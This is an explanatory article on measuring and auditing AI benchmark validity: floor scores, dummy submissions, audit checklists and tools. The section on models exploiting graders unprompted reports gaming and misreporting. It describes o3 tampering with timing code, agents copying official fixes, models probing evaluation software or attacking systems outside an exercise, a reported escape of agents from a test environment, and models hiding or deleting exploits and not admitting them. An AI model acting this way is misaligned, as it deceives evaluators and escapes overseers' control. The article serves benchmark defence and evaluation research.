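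Checks on voters also can't catch someone who votes honestly on carefully chosen prompts. Fleisig and colleagues propose grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. They tested a different defense against added copies, a formula that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. It cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

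## What a degenerate submission's score says about the ranking

A high floor score shows that the scorer can reward a worthless entry. It takes further evidence to show that entrants on the leaderboard earned undeserved scores this way, and separate evidence to show that the published order is wrong.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A worthless entry can fool the scorer | The official harness gives a degenerate submission more credit than chance would |
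| A listed entrant fooled the scorer | Records of that entrant's runs show what it did and that it got credit for it |
| The order is wrong | At least two entrants change places when someone rescores them without the undeserved credit |

A leaderboard's ranking can be wrong even if no entrant tried to cheat. Shao and colleagues found that an empty submission got full marks on WildClawBench, an agent benchmark, and zero once the harness checked that the submission was valid. An agent that simply failed would benefit from such a flaw.

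Entrants can also exploit a benchmark heavily without changing the order. Shao and colleagues examined 494 passing runs on Frontier Science, a set of research problems, and found that the score was misleading in about two-thirds of them, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. If we count the misleading passes as failures, GPT-5.5 falls from 59% (283 of 480 runs) to 21% and Kimi-k2.6 falls from 44% (211 of 480) to 13%, so GPT-5.5 still leads.

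### Correcting for guesses

The usual correction for a floor score comes from multiple-choice tests. Suppose a system can really solve a share a of the tasks and passes each of the others by luck with probability f, the floor. Its score is then

s = a + (1 − a) · f

and solving for a gives

a = (s − f) / (1 − f)

A score of 62% on a four-option test becomes (0.62 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 49%.

This correction cannot change a ranking if every entrant has the same floor, because it shifts and stretches all the scores in the same way. It can still show that a whole leaderboard is closer to chance than it looks.

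The formula also assumes that an entrant passes tasks it can't solve only by chance. But a do-nothing agent always passes the same tasks, and a real agent may do better or worse on them than chance would predict. In this invented example, a do-nothing agent passes 19 of 50 tasks, the same floor as on τ-bench's airline tasks.

| | The 19 tasks the dummy passes | The other 31 tasks | All 50 tasks |
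|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | 19 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 19 (38%) |
| Agent A | 15 (79%) | 5 (16%) | 20 (40%) |
| Agent B | 4 (21%) | 14 (45%) | 18 (36%) |

A leads B by 40% to 36% overall, but on the tasks that the dummy fails, B leads by 45% to 16%. The guessing correction gives A about 3% and B about −3%. B's negative score suggests that it can't do any of the tasks, although it passed 14 that require real work.

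A's overall lead is a weighted sum of its leads on the two groups of tasks:

0.38 × (79% − 21%) + 0.62 × (16% − 45%) = 22 − 18 = 4 points

The tasks that the dummy passes can contribute at most f, here 38 points, to anyone's lead. An entrant that leads another by more than f must therefore also be ahead on the remaining tasks. This gives a quick check for any leaderboard with a fixed floor. On WebArena, an agent that returns nothing scores 4.4%, so the tasks it passes cannot account for all of a six-point lead. With a floor of 38%, such tasks could account for most of the leads that people care about.

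B isn't necessarily the better agent. It failed 15 tasks that an idle program passes. If those tasks were forbidden requests, B may have granted many of them, and an airline might prefer A for that reason. The airline can decide for itself if the leaderboard reports scores on the tasks an idle program passes separately from scores on the rest.

### Which passes to exclude

Excluding the tasks that a dummy passes makes sense only if passing them requires nothing of a submission. A null model that always answers C on a multiple-choice test passes the same questions every time, but those questions are not faulty. Removing them would leave a test on which C is never correct, and also removing the questions that "always A", "always B" and "always D" pass would leave no questions. If the evaluator shuffles the options, the constant answer passes different questions, which suggests that its passes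 are luck and that the guessing correction is the right adjustment.

If the dummy or the scorer is partly random, the evaluator can run the dummy twice and count the tasks it passes both times. A dummy that scores 25% each time would pass about 6% of the tasks twice (0.25 × 0.25) if every task were equally likely to be passed by luck, and 25% if it passed the same tasks in every run. A result in between means that some tasks are easier to pass by luck than others.

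Neither method works for exploit submissions. BenchJack's exploits scored 100% on several benchmarks. On those benchmarks, the formula would divide by zero, and excluding every task the exploits passed would leave none to score. If the tuned constant response's 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 were the floor, the best verified entry's score would fall from 57.5% to about −215%. The formula gives these absurd results because it subtracts credit that ordinary entrants never received. An exploit's score is relevant to another entrant's score only if that entrant did something similar.

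### When a dummy passes nothing

A dummy that fails every task in a sample might still pass some tasks outside it. If its chance of passing a task is p, its chance of failing n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a submission passes none of 500 tasks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true pass rate is about 0.6%. If it passes none of 50, the limit is about 6%, which is enough to matter when comparing two closely matched systems.

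The rule assumes that the tasks are independent and randomly sampled from the tasks the claim covers. Benchmark tasks often aren't independent. If one script grades all 500, it may handle an empty reply correctly on every task or on none, so the 500 zeros amount to little more than one observation. Running the same 50 tasks ten times doesn't give 500 independent observations either.

If the evaluator ran the dummy on every task and the scorer always gives the same verdict, the floor on that benchmark is exactly zero and needs no upper limit. The rule is useful when the dummy ran on only a sample, when the scorer's verdicts vary, or when the designers will add similar tasks later.

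A score of zero also applies only to the dummy that received it. Zheng and colleagues' boastful replies won less than 1% of the time under the judge that their counterfeit template later fooled. An evaluator who reports a zero should therefore name the dummy and give the sample size.

### The case for trusting the ranking

Sceptics can argue that this matters little for real leaderboards, because an exploit submission comes from a deliberate search for a flaw. Nobody who wants to sell a chatbot would train it to answer every question with fake grading instructions, so a judge could fail on every such text and still be reliable for all the entries it receives in practice.

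They can add that a cheat on this scale would be easy to spot. The null model gives the same gibberish answer to all 805 prompts, and AlpacaEval's maintainers labelled it as adversarial. Any programmer who opened an exploit patch for SWE-bench Verified would see that it changes how the tests report their results and leaves the bug unfixed. An entrant that cheated this way would risk its reputation to move up a few places in the ranking.

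A scorer can also be exploitable and still rank honest systems well. AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, and the null model's success did not change that figure. The ranking also stays the same if all entrants get about the same amount of undeserved credit, as the Frontier Science results illustrate.

Shao and colleagues have some further evidence for the sceptics. They audited 2,385 runs on 15 agent benchmarks and found no misleading scores in five sets of runs. The largest of these sets had 300 runs and the smallest had 60, so the rule of three gives upper limits of 1% and 5% on their rates of misleading scores. The limits should be somewhat higher, because the audit tool found only 29 of 38 cases of copying in a sample of Frontier Science runs that people had labelled. Four of the five clean sets are also internal test suites,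 which may be better protected than public benchmarks.

These arguments are fairly convincing for chatbot benchmarks, where there is no evidence that any entrant has used a template exploit. They are much weaker for agent benchmarks, because the model may find an exploit during an ordinary run without the entrant planning it.

### Models that exploit graders unprompted

The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to Wang and colleagues, it got about a quarter of its correct answers by searching the project's commit history, its record of past code changes, and copying the official fix. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%. It would probably have solved some of those tasks without copying, so its real ability lies between the two figures. The copied patches did fix the bugs, so the fault was in task validity.

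In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm, evaluated OpenAI's o3 before its release. According to OpenAI's summary, o3 tried to hack the reward in roughly 1% of attempts, but the rate varied a lot between tasks. In one task, which required making a calculation run faster on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded almost no time. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* describes another case, in which o3 found reference values that the benchmark had already computed and returned them as its own results.

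Wang and colleagues attribute a much higher figure to METR, more than 30% of runs for o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That can't be an average over all the attempts OpenAI summarised. It may refer to a smaller group of tasks that were easier to hack, since o3's rate on the graphics-chip task was already 21%. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* also discusses reward hacking by the model when it works as an agent.

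The behaviour has continued in newer models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for it in tests of hacking skill, where a model must find a hidden string of characters without going outside the permitted systems. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked computers outside the exercise or probed the evaluation software for the answer. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives the rates for five models, from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, many of which presumably failed.

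InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions a more serious case. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Unequal rates of cheating

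Cheating can change the order of models on a leaderboard if some cheat more often or more successfully than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, is evidence that models differ in how often they cheat. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

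Suppose one cheating run in ten turns a failure into a pass. A model that cheats in 62.8% of its runs would gain 6.3 points, while one that cheats in 0.8% would gain less than 0.1. That difference is larger than many gaps between neighbouring entries on a leaderboard.

The one-in-ten figure is invented, however, and Gray Swan's rates can't supply the real one. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test counts several kinds of misconduct, including crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, which would not necessarily raise a benchmark score. The rates also come from Gray Swan's own scenarios, and a model's rate on a particular leaderboard depends on which ways of cheating that leaderboard makes possible. AISI found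 no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, so an evaluator can't estimate the bias from capability either.

Another way to measure a model's tendency to cheat is to set tasks that cannot be done honestly. *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* (Reiter) describes ImpossibleBench, whose software tests contradict one another. For example, they might require a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. Any pass is therefore a cheat, and GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases. As with a degenerate submission, the correct score is known to be zero, but here the task makes success impossible, so a positive score is evidence about the entrant as well as the scorer. The 76% figure probably overstates how often GPT-5 cheats on ordinary tasks, which usually have an honest solution.

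### Would anyone notice?

Careful inspection does catch cheating. AISI reads the records of its runs by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge it has not missed any cheating. METR also found o3's hacks and scored the successful ones as zero.

But this takes a lot of work, and the quicker methods are unreliable. When AISI asked models about runs in which they had tried to cheat, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they described the action as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. An automated monitor was more useful, but AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. Wang and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview in which the model deleted its exploit after running it.

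Some exploits would look innocent even to a person who read the code, and Shao and colleagues built several test cases of this kind. In one, a benchmark timed a program after a warm-up run on the same inputs. The program stored its answers during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed run. Storing results is a normal way to make software faster, so only someone who knew the inputs were the same would see that the score no longer measured the speed of the calculation. In another, the task was to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects, and a method that relied on this order raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639.

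A leaderboard that receives only final answers can't make these checks, because it has no record of how the entrant produced the answers. Reiter doubts that developers have much reason to make them either. He thinks AI companies treat benchmarks as marketing, since a good result raises a company's valuation and later criticism from academics doesn't lower it. This is an opinion about motives, and the companies' own reports of cheating by their models are some evidence against it.

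### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

After finding the cheating, an evaluator still has to choose how to count it. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. Its score is 40% if the cheats count as failures, 60% if they count as successes, and 50% (40 out of 80) if the evaluator discards those tasks. A rival that solves 45 tasks without cheating is ahead under the first rule and behind under the other two.

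Counting cheats as failures is the safest rule for a leaderboard, but it can underestimate ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding those tasks assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when a task is hard. Running the same tasks again with the shortcut closed would show how many the model can solve, but this requires a new evaluation.

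METR (2026) ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent program. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

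| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which is why that interval is so wide.

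The choice affects the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that an estimate of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. An estimate of over 270 hours would presumably have put it above both. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

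### Wrong positions on SWE-bench Verified

The most specific published claim that a leaderboard's ranking is wrong concerns SWE-bench Verified. Zhu and colleagues say that 24% of its top 50 positions are incorrect because the benchmark's tests miss important cases. They cite earlier work for this figure, including a study by Yu and colleagues. They also report Yu and colleagues' finding that agents could pass 26 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (5.2%) without producing a correct patch.

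The claim is about real entries that passed weak tests. Their passing is evidence that the ranking is wrong, but not that anyone cheated, since an honest agent can write a patch that fixes the obvious case and misses a rare one.

The percentage also gives little indication of how wrong the order was. Twelve incorrect positions out of 50 could mean that six pairs of neighbours were swapped, which would hardly matter to a reader, or that the system in first place belonged in twelfth and the eleven below it should each move up by one. A better summary would show how many places each entry moved and how much its score changed.

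### Why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and it advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: contamination and tests that reject correct work. Dummy submissions played no part in the announcement, which came about three months before Wang and colleagues published their exploit.

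To examine the tests, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description did not mention. One set of tests imported a function by name, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description had left out.
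- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

Wang and colleagues describe this audit as finding tests that incorrect solutions could pass, but OpenAI reported the opposite problem, tests that correct solutions could fail. An auditor cannot detect that problem from a null model's score.

The audit covered tasks that a strong model found difficult, so its 59.4% rate is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. That rate amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the unaudited tasks.

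The evidence of contamination was that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce specific details of some tasks or their official fixes. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, its reasoning showed that it had recalled a parameter that the tests required but the description did not. Contamination distorts scores more when a test requires an unstated detail, because a model trained on the answer can pass while an equally skilled model that wasn't will fail. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, and the best published score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Contamination could therefore change the order at the top, but OpenAI did not publish a corrected ranking that would show whether it had.

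The Decoder points out that OpenAI may also have had a strategic interest in the decision, because a contaminated benchmark can make competing models look better than they are. Even if so, the tests were still faulty, and OpenAI's own model was among those that had memorized the answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks can still be passed, since the best models' pass rate had reached 80.3%. Some of the faults can raise an entrant's score. For 9.4% of the tasks, or about 69, the main problem human reviewers chose most often was that an incomplete fix could pass the tests. OpenAI's agent-assisted review put that share at 4.1%, or about 30 tasks.

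## How to audit a benchmark before publishing its ranking

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro before auditing it. A benchmark's developers can check for many of the same faults before anyone relies on its scores.

| Step | What a pass means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the score each dummy should get | The team will recognise an excessive score | If nobody can name a score, the task or the scorer is poorly defined |
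| 2. Run empty, constant, random and input-blind entries | They earn no more than expected | The tasks or the scorer give undeserved credit |
| 3. Run the reference solution | The tasks are solvable and the scorer accepts at least one correct solution to each | A task is broken or the scorer rejects correct work |
| 4. Have an agent search for exploits within fixed rules | This agent found nothing with the time and access it had | A tested model could get credit the same way |
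| 5. Inspect every task that a dummy passes | Luck explains the passes | The team learns whether to fix the task or the scorer |
| 6. Repair | The dummies fail and honest solutions still pass | The flaw is still open, or the repair blocks honest work |
| 7. Rerun after any change of judge, harness or tasks | The earlier results still hold | The change introduced a flaw or reopened an old one |
| 8. Publish the floor beside the entrants | Readers can see what score requires no ability | Readers can't tell whether anyone ran the test |

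### Predicting the floor

A team should write down the floor score it expects before it sees the actual one, because afterwards it can easily persuade itself that a score of 9% is normal. It can often calculate the expected score exactly. An entry that always answers C should pass only the questions whose correct answer is C, and an empty reply to an open question should score zero. For random labels, the team needs the standard deviation as well as the average.

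For agent tasks, the score of an agent that does nothing can be predicted from the reference solutions. Counting the τ-bench airline tasks that require no text and whose reference solution changes nothing would have predicted the 38% floor without running any agent.

### Dummies and reference solutions

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) treats the grader as a program that needs its own tests, with inputs whose correct verdict is known:

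- An agent that accomplishes nothing has to fail, and so does one that states the required outputs without making the required changes.
- The reference solution has to pass.
- An accepted alternative spelling of a required output has to pass.

The paper describes a real grader that needed these tests. The grader determined the correct final state by replaying the reference solution in the agent's environment, and it didn't undo the changes afterwards. A harness that graded an episode after the session had ended would therefore grade the reference solution's work instead of the agent's. Running only the reference solution wouldn't reveal this fault, because it would pass. A do-nothing agent would presumably pass too, which would expose the fault immediately.

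A dummy can also score zero because the grader never ran. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that, in records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the grader had run in 98% of the episodes for one agent program but in only 51% for a general-purpose one. On 41 tasks, grading the missing episodes raised the general-purpose program's accuracy from 30% to 43%, while the other program's accuracy barely changed. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, but in 23 of the ungraded episodes, the agent had made the change that its task required.

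These tasks look like τ-bench tasks, so missing grades may partly explain why several strong models scored below a do-nothing agent on that leaderboard. A do-nothing agent run through the same program might also have gone ungraded. If so, its zero would have looked like a valid score. The harness should record whether the grader ran in each episode, and the team should compare the share of graded episodes across entrants.

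### Attacks with a stated budget

An agent that searches for exploits should have only the access that a tested model has, as BenchJack's rules require. The team should also decide in advance how much the agent knows and how long it may try, since "no exploit found" means little without these details. Zeng and colleagues tested their repaired benchmarks with new agents that had not seen the earlier attacks and repairs, and allowed three attempts per task. A public benchmark also needs a test in which the attacker reads the grader's code.

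Ordinary runs can also reveal shortcuts. Before adding a task, *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of healthcare tasks, runs several leading agents on it and reviews the transcripts, partly by hand and partly with a language model. It redesigns the task if an agent found an unintended shortcut, such as an evaluation script left in the container, or if more than one answer is reasonable. Agents take these shortcuts without being told to cheat, which makes the shortcuts especially relevant to a real ranking.

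### Inspection and repair

Someone then has to read the dummy's output on each task it passed to find out whether the cause was luck, the task or the scorer. A good repair stops the scorer from relying on anything the agent can fake. *Anchor* (2026) includes purchasing tasks in Odoo, a business management program, and scores the agent partly on how little it spends. The agent can type the unit price into an order, so a scorer that used that price would reward it for typing a low number. Anchor's scorer instead recalculates the cost from the vendors' real offers and deducts credit if the typed price doesn't match them.

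Shao and colleagues advise repeating the checks after any change to the tasks, agents, harness or evaluators. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scanned financial records, reports that an external service changed its list of tools during the evaluation. A company that hosts an LLM judge could also change the judge, so a leaderboard that uses a hosted judge should rerun its dummies on a schedule.

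Repairing a benchmark also makes its old scores incomparable with new ones. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up programs, revised its task statements, checks and evaluation platform between versions 1.0 and 1.1, and its developers don't compare scores across the two. Leaving old entries in the table would favour whoever had benefited from the flaw.

### An example with three kinds of task

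Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks. An answer key grades 100 four-option questions, an LLM judge marks 60 short answers against reference answers, and the harness grades 40 agent tasks by their final state. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Entry | Tasks | Expected passes | First run | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 100 multiple-choice | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Model that sees only the options | 100 multiple-choice | About 25 | 41 | 30 |
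| Worst of ten near-empty replies | 60 short-answer | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Do-nothing agent | 40 agent | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Exploit-seeking agent | 40 agent | 0 | 40 | 1 |
| Reference solution | All 200 | 200 | 197 | 200 |

The constant entry gets exactly the score expected from the answer key, so there is nothing to fix. The options-only model scores almost four standard deviations above chance. The team reads the questions the model answered correctly, finds that the correct option is often the longest, and rewrites those questions. The model then scores 30, which is consistent with chance.

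The near-empty reply that passed 12 questions was a blank, so the team makes the harness reject blanks before they reach the judge. On the rerun, a reply containing only a colon passes 7 questions, so the team replaces the judge. The do-nothing agent passed six tasks. Four of them involve forbidden requests, and the team pairs each with a permitted one. The other two started in the correct state by mistake, and the team corrects their starting states.

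The exploit-seeking agent passed all 40 agent tasks by writing to the file the harness read the score from. After the team moved the grader to a separate machine, the agent passed only one task, by finding the answer online. The reference solution failed three tasks. On two of them it gave correct answers in an unexpected unit, and the third was missing a file.

Suppose system A passed 118 tasks in the first run and system B passed 115, but the old judge accepted five blank answers that A returned when it ran out of time. Without those five, B leads by 115 to 113. The team should rerun both systems on the repaired benchmark and publish their scores with the dummies' results, including the one exploit that still works.

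### Two checklists

Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in July 2025. It has 10 items on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on reporting. The Agent-Eval Checklist, which Wang and colleagues published with BenchJack in May 2026, has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups.

| Subject | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Agent-Eval Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial entries | Report the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing (R.13) | Run an agent that gives empty responses on every task, and treat any score above zero as a flaw (L3) |
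| Reference solution | Provide an automatic solver (T.9) | No item |
| Attacks | Look for implementation bugs, for example by checking surprising results in pilot runs (T.10) | Review each input to the scorer as if the agent controlled it (A1), then attack the whole pipeline (A2) |
| Separation of agent and grader | Isolate the agent from the correct answers (T.5) | Six questions, starting with whether the grader runs outside the agent's container |
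| Publication | 13 items, including statistical significance and known flaws | No item |

A team would benefit from using both lists. BenchJack's is more specific about how to run the tests, but a team could answer yes to all its questions without publishing the results. Neither list covers input-blind systems or constant replies other than an empty one, so a team that followed both could still miss a judge that rejects an empty reply but accepts a lone colon.

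Zhu and colleagues based item R.13 on what happened with τ-bench. They applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, and nine got no credit for this item: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. The tenth, GAIA, got credit for reporting a search engine's performance. A search engine can find real answers, so it isn't a degenerate submission, and it seems none of the ten had published a true floor score. Six had reported human performance, which takes far more effort to measure than a floor score.

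The checklist comes with an example report for BIRD, a benchmark of database queries. The report gives a do-nothing agent's score as 0%, "confirming the rigor of our evaluation implementation". That claim is too strong, because the report also estimates that 11.65% of BIRD's reference queries are wrong, a fault that no do-nothing agent could reveal. Its treatment of ranks is more useful. After allowing for wrong references and sampling error, it gives the top system, which scored 74.9%, a possible rank anywhere from 1st to 13th.

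### Benchmarks that now publish a floor

Several benchmarks from 2026 report trivial agents, although nobody appears to have surveyed how common this is.

- *CFAgentBench* (2026), on construction finance, reports a do-nothing agent alongside three language-model agents. It scores zero on all 40 tasks, and the reference solution passes all 40.
- Anchor's do-nothing agent gets zero on all 300 tasks, and its reference solution gets full marks on all 300. Both go through the same test script as real agents.
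- TreasuryQA Bench fills in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and marks its trivial-agent item "Partly". Its developers report that a reply with no number fails and so does a known wrong answer.
- *Agentick* (2026), a set of 37 decision-making tasks, builds the floor into its scale.

Agentick's formula is

score = (agent's return − random agent's return) / (reference policy's return − random agent's return)

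where the return is the total reward in an episode. If a random agent earns 20, the reference policy 80 and the tested agent 50, the score is 0.5. The random agent always gets 0, so readers can see at once whether an entrant beats it. But they can't see from the scale alone how much reward random actions earned, so the raw returns are worth publishing too.

These are encouraging examples, but a zero for a do-nothing agent is the easiest result to get.

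### Tools that read the tasks

Degenerate submissions can't reveal whether the scorer marks correct answers wrong. Two tools from 2026 use language models to search a task's files for such faults.

*BenchGuard: Who Guards the Benchmarks?* describes a chemistry task in ScienceAgentBench that required agents to list drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecular structures, while the grading script checked for a drug's ordinary name. An agent that followed the instructions would fail. In another task, the instructions named one heart-recording file and the reference solution read a different one. Both tasks had passed several rounds of human review.

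*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit, which does similar work on a larger scale. One agent collects a task's files, and a second looks for faults in the instructions, the environment and the evaluation. It can also read records of past runs. The paper's examples include a test that failed correct programs for omitting a final line break, and a task that told the agent to inspect the project's history with a program that wasn't installed.

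Recall is the share of known faults that a tool finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real. The table compares the tools on faults that experts or maintainers had confirmed, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the auditor throughout. The second number in each cell also counts partial matches.

| Benchmark (known faults) | Tool | Recall | Findings that match a known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
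| BIXBench (24) | BenchGuard | 54.2% / 79.2% | 38.7% / 67.7% |
| BIXBench (24) | Auto Benchmark Audit | 62.5% / 79.2% | 50.0% / 71.4% |
| ScienceAgentBench (12) | BenchGuard | 83.3% / 91.7% | Not given / 58.1% |
| ScienceAgentBench (12) | Auto Benchmark Audit | 83.3% / 91.7% | 40.7% / 51.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (21) | Auto Benchmark Audit | 66.7% / 81.0% | 58.3% / 70.8% |

The ScienceAgentBench recall figures are the least informative, because BenchGuard's own audits had found those 12 faults before the benchmark's authors confirmed them. Independent experts identified the faults in BIXBench, but the tools differ there by only two faults out of 24.

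The last column understates precision because a finding that matches no known fault may still be correct. In one BIXBench task, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models that BenchGuard tested flagged this, which the experts had missed. When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had people check 56 of their tool's major findings, 73% were correct under a strict standard and 91% with partial credit.

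Combining BenchGuard's five models raised exact recall on BIXBench to 20 of 24 faults. It also produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates, for 50 tasks. Running the models cost $14.38, and a person needed less than an hour to sort through the findings that matched no known fault.

Across 168 benchmarks and 34,285 tasks, Auto Benchmark Audit flagged major issues in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major issues ranged from 13.2% for mathematics benchmarks to 42.2% for safety and alignment benchmarks. If the strict precision of 73% held across all the benchmarks, about 19% of all tasks would have major issues. This estimate is rough because the checked findings came from only 12 benchmarks.

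Excluding the flagged tasks raised models' average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some rankings. The higher averages are consistent with many of the flagged tasks being impossible, but removing any set of hard tasks would also raise them, and the new rankings aren't necessarily better. Hand-checking provides stronger evidence. People judged 92% of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified to be strictly correct.

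Neither tool replaces the dummy submissions. A team can't learn from a judge's prompt that the judge will accept a colon as an answer, but it can easily find out by submitting one. Records of real runs matter too, because when Auto Benchmark Audit read only the task files, it flagged as major only about half of the major issues it found with those records.

### What a clean audit can miss

In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and OSWorld credit for item T.10 because they had found no vulnerabilities in the implementations. Ten months later, BenchJack's exploits passed every task in SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld and all but one in MLE-bench. The earlier reviewers were experienced and had just found serious flaws in other benchmarks, but their result applied only to the attacks they had considered.

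Automated checks can also miss exploits. *BenchProbe* (bettyguo, 2026) searches a benchmark's code, without running it, for eight known kinds of exploit. Of its 120 verdicts on 15 benchmarks, 21 were "vulnerable", 14 were inconclusive and 85 were passes. According to its documentation, a pass means only that none of the audited patterns is reachable.

Strict repairs can also reject honest work. On KernelBench, an automated repair loop blocked every attack but also every honest solution. Running honest agents before and after each repair helps catch this. But in Zeng and colleagues' tests, as in most, the benchmark's own grader decides whether an honest attempt succeeded. If the old and new versions both reject a correct solution, the comparison shows no change, so a person should read a sample of the failures as well as the passes.

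Almost any team can run dummy submissions and file-reading tools, but exploit searches need many agent runs, and repairs can take hundreds of hours of engineers' time. Zhong and colleagues reduce the repair work by keeping a shared pool of defences, so that a fix for one task can protect others. A small team without the resources for an exploit search can still run the dummy submissions and say in its report that it tested nothing else.

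### Whether to publish an exploit

There is a good case for publishing the details of an exploit. People who already use the ranking need to know that its scores may be inflated, and other benchmarks may share the flaw. The details also let outsiders check the claim. Keeping them secret offers limited protection when tested models find exploits by themselves.

The main argument against publishing a working exploit is that entrants can copy it with little skill. A tested agent might also find it online, or a developer might train a model on it by accident. Some flaws have no quick fix. Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks with poor isolation need a redesign, and a published exploit keeps working until that happens.

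BenchJack's code is public, and its paper includes examples of exploits. BenchProbe's policy is more cautious. It gives a benchmark's authors 90 days' private notice before listing a new exploit in its public table, and they can request another scan at any time.

A private notice period seems right for exploits that took real effort to find. The team can publish the floor score and the general type of flaw immediately, then release the exploit code after the repair or the end of the notice period. Simple dummy submissions, such as blank ones, need no delay because anyone can think of them. Entries that predate the repair should carry a warning until somebody rescores them.

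### Who could require an audit

No organisation appears to require floor scores. Leaderboard hosts could require them most directly, by refusing to list a benchmark that lacks a score for a do-nothing agent or a constant reply. Hosts run the harness or receive its results, so they could also run these degenerate submissions themselves.

Academic conferences could ask for floor scores when they review benchmark papers. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, already has authors answer a checklist about limitations, reproducibility, error bars and other subjects. Adding a question about trivial baselines would take little work. AI companies, government evaluators and large buyers could also decline to rely on scores from benchmarks that have no published floor score.

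A rule requiring dummy submissions should name the dummies for each kind of scorer. If it asked only for "a trivial baseline", it could easily become a formality, because most teams would submit an empty reply, report zero and stop. For an answer key, the rule should require label counts and a model that never sees the input. For an LLM judge, it should require a range of near-empty and constant replies, and for agent tasks, a do-nothing agent and an exploit search. It should also require the reference solution's score.
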